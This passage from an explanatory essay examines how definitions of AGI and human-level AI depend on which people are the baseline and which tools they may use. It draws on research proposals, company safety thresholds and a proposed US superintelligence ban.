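In one memory test, the AI reads a new 3,000-word story and answers questions about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory. A system that saved notes on the story and looked them up could probably answer most of the questions, but Hendrycks and colleagues would treat the notes as a contortion. They would presumably say the same of Otto's notebook. But they don't object to every added part. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's own network as it learns.

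The exception for current affairs is reasonable, because a model's training stops while adults keep hearing the news. But it lets search make up for a missing memory, which they object to elsewhere. One sample question is whether Microsoft is worth more than five trillion dollars, which plenty of well-educated adults would have to look up.

The human side is less consistent about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly borrow their pass marks from existing tests instead of testing a new group of adults, so the tools people had vary from test to test. For full marks in science, for example, an AI needs the top grade on two of the AP exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American students take at the end of advanced school courses. Students may use calculators in the physics and chemistry exams. The well-educated adult in this definition therefore has a calculator for some subjects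 and effectively no tools for others.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definitions, praises this approach for specifying exactly whom AI is compared with. It also finds that the definition doesn't make clear whether an AI may rely on a person's prompts, even though skilled prompting can help a model as much as a calculator helps a student.

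### Testing the whole system

Burnell and colleagues also divide cognition into ten abilities, but they would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the people it is compared with the same tools. As the first section described, they admit that crediting a system for its tools is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator, and that internet search would spoil a test of memory.

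They accept those costs partly because they want to measure what a system can do, however it does it. They deliberately take no position on how an AI's memory should work. They also point out that the human brain has specialised parts, so a system shouldn't lose credit for having them too. Their list of abilities includes tool use. If a system came with a file for saving notes, they could count the notes as part of its memory.

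Under the rule Burnell and colleagues propose, if the system may keep notes during the story test, people must be allowed to as well. Almost everyone with good notes would get nearly full marks, so the test would show very little about how the system compares with people, which is what Burnell and colleagues want to measure. To get a useful result, they would probably have to take the notes away from both sides, and the system would then fail, as it would under the rules of Hendrycks and colleagues. Burnell and colleagues say that such decisions need to be made separately for each test.

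The two groups are therefore likely to agree about memory tests and disagree about tests of broader abilities, such as solving a practical problem over several days. Burnell and colleagues could let both people and AI systems keep notes, then compare who solves the problem. For Hendrycks and colleagues, a system that did well on such a test would still lack a tenth of what AGI requires. An employer would care more about whether the system solved the problem, while a researcher who wants to know why it fails on longer projects would learn more from what Hendrycks and colleagues find missing.

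Neither proposal has yet produced results for the models of late 2026. The website for *A Definition of AGI* gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Burnell and colleagues presented profiles of imaginary systems while they were building the tests.

### Safety rules tied to past years

AI companies have had to be more exact about tools in their safety policies, because they couldn't tell from a vague threshold when to add safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the company watches for, bases one threshold for biological and chemical weapons on how much a model helps a novice. The baseline is a novice with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

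The date prevents a series of small steps from going unnoticed. Five models in a row could each add four percentage points to a novice's chance of success. None would look especially dangerous compared with the one before it, but together they would add 20 points.

For AI research, the same document uses a different baseline year, 2024. A model reaches the threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to how they worked that year, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. They already had AI to help them write code by then, so the baseline includes people using AI, but it doesn't rise with each new model because the year is fixed.

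In the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set one threshold at AI that could produce two years' worth of AI progress in one year, based on the average rate between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic measured progress by effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one would be 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold, which it rounded to about 1,000. The baseline is what the whole field achieved with the tools it had in those years.

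Another threshold in the same policy was AI that could fully automate the work of a remote, entry-level researcher at Anthropic. This sounds more concrete, but it isn't tied to the job as it was on a particular date. If junior researchers hand their routine coding to Claude, their job becomes whatever Claude can't yet do, and the threshold gets harder to reach.

Whether AI progress has doubled in speed depends on which years it is compared with. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Anthropic's 2025 threshold also required a doubling, but METR used a later baseline, when researchers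 already had considerable help from AI. If progress was already faster then than it had been on average since 2018, a comparison with the earlier years would show more than a doubling. METR also measured success on tasks rather than effective compute, so its estimate can't establish whether Anthropic's models have met the threshold.

### A ban without a stated baseline

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. In a summary of their plans, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they define superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many different areas. The summary doesn't specify which humans they mean or what those humans may use.

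News reports on the bill itself describe a higher threshold. Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also uses "exceeds". The difference between matching and exceeding people is crucial if those people may use the newest AI. An AI can't beat a person who copies its answers, so a ban on systems that exceed people might never apply, whereas a ban on systems that match people could apply as soon as people had nothing to add to the AI's answers.

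With other baselines, the ban could cover too much. Current models already beat people without tools on a broad range of written tests, so the sponsors' summary could describe AI that millions of people use. If the comparison is with experts who have their usual software, far fewer systems would be at risk of being banned. Cappelletti reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases, so a developer would want to know which baseline applies.

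Sanders and Casar are clearer about the AI's side. Their definition includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. Connecting a model to a search engine or a program that runs code is an easy modification, so the AI would probably be judged with tools. Without a similar provision for people, a court could compare an AI that has tools with people who don't.

The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This implicitly compares the AI with everyone, using everything they have, including other AI. It is the most demanding baseline in the bill, and it doesn't require choosing between average people and experts.

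The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits. Reason quotes the first as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and argues that the sponsors' description of today's AI already fits it. Roll Call mentions another, the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Both "accelerate" and "uplift" require a baseline. OpenAI chose 2021 for weapons and 2024 for research, and a regulator enforcing the bill would need to choose its own dates or set the baseline some other way.

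An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, has a similar gap. LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*, describes systems that match or exceed human cognition across "most" domains and doesn't mention people's tools. The bill would have the government assess such systems, so the ambiguity would do less harm than in a criminal ban.

### What AGI requires under each baseline

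Throughout the table, an AI counts as AGI if it at least matches a typical adult on the full range of cognitive tasks. The rows differ only in which tools the adult has, except for the last row, which replaces the adult with an organisation.

| What people may use | What the AI must match | Does the bar move? | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | What people can do in their heads, including remembering new things for days | Slowly, as education and habits change | Well ahead on many written tests; GPT-5 had no lasting memory of its own in 2025 |
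| Pencil and paper | The same, plus written calculation and notes | Slowly | Ahead in written mathematics; unproven across all tasks |
| Ordinary software and the internet, but no AI assistant | Most of what people do at a desk | Yes, as software improves | Ahead at finding obscure facts online (88% against about 25%); unproven across whole jobs |
| The tools of a named year | The same, as people did it that year | No | Much the same, where researchers recorded what people used |
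| The newest AI | What a person and the AI achieve together | Yes, with every new model | Level in top correspondence chess; slightly behind on AppSci-Bench (0.54 against 0.58) |
| A whole organisation | Work that no single person could do | Yes | Unproven; Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis together, as Mowshowitz recounts |

No row gives a clear yes, but the reasons differ. In the first four rows, AI is ahead on many of the tasks researchers have measured, and the main obstacle is the lack of results for the full range of tasks. When people can use the newest AI, they sometimes still contribute something, although the AppSci-Bench lead is based on only 14 human attempts.

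On single tasks, the choice of baseline can decide whether an AI counts as human-level. The AI that found 88% of BrowseComp's obscure facts is far above human level if people have only a browser, but not if they can use the same AI. Tools could have the opposite effect on remembering a story after two days, where a model loses to people if neither has notes but might tie with them if both do.

For other claims, the choice of non-AI baseline hardly matters. GPT-6 Astra scores about 30 points higher than PhD-level experts on GPQA, while web access seems to have raised the non-experts' scores by less than a third as much.

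### Which people and how many tasks

Suppose an AI is at the 95th percentile of adults on nine of the ten abilities that Burnell and colleagues list, and at the 30th percentile on attention. This AI easily meets a definition of AGI that requires matching the typical adult on most of the abilities, but fails one that requires matching the typical adult on all ten. Giving people calculators or a search engine would probably lower the AI's rank in reasoning or memory, but not by enough to change either result, and it would make little difference to its rank in attention.

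Requiring at least median performance on every ability is also a harder test than it sounds, because few adults would pass it. Half of all adults are above the median on any one ability, but if the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one adult in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. The actual share would be higher, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, a plausible figure, and scores followed a bell curve, about one adult in 11 would pass.

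The standard that Hendrycks and colleagues set is higher still in places. For full marks on inductive reasoning, an AI has to reach the 90th percentile of people on a test of completing patterns of shapes. Full marks in mathematics require multivariate calculus. They acknowledge that a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in everything they test, not just someone with a degree. Many well-educated adults would not count as "human-level" by this measure.

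The word "skilled" has a similar effect in *Levels of AGI*. Morris and colleagues would compare an AI's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. If the same rule applies to every task, the AI has to match the median lawyer at law, the median programmer at programming and the median chemist at chemistry. No single person can do that, so even the "Competent" level is closer to an organisation's ability than to an individual's. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this by restricting their tests to things that one well-educated person might know.

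Morris and colleagues don't require success on every task, since individual people don't manage that either. They expect the required proportion of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, and leave the exact figure for later research. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on a total score, because an AI could score 90% while having no long-term memory. An assistant without long-term memory would have to relearn its job every day.

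### Is "human" too vague to set a threshold?

Defining a human threshold involves so many choices that some people doubt it can mean much. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) that no level of capability will bring sudden effects, so it matters little when AI crosses any particular line. AI Impacts notes that if human-level AI must be at least as good as people at every skill, the first one will be far better than people at many of them. If it only has to be competitive with people overall, with strengths making up for weaknesses, the term is hard to define. For example, a company may pay more for a microscope than for a worker, but that doesn't make the microscope a superhuman worker.

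These are good reasons not to treat AGI as a single date, but comparisons with people are still meaningful because some baselines are harder to beat than others. Tools usually help, so an AI that clearly beats experts who have a browser and ordinary software would almost certainly beat average people who have neither, and one that loses to average people without tools would also lose to experts with them. Vagueness about the baseline matters for the cases in between, which currently include most claims about AGI.

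A threshold can depend on human performance without using the word "human." OpenAI's weapons threshold depends on what novices could do with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold depends on how fast researchers worked between 2018 and 2024. Both are more precise than "human-level" because the companies specified whose work they meant and when. A threshold of $100 billion in profit avoids a human baseline, but a popular product that nobody considers intelligent could meet it.

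How precise a threshold must be depends on the consequences of crossing it. Burnell and colleagues can report ten percentiles for a system and let readers disagree about whether to call it AGI, but a jury deciding whether a developer had broken a ban on superintelligence would have to answer yes or no.
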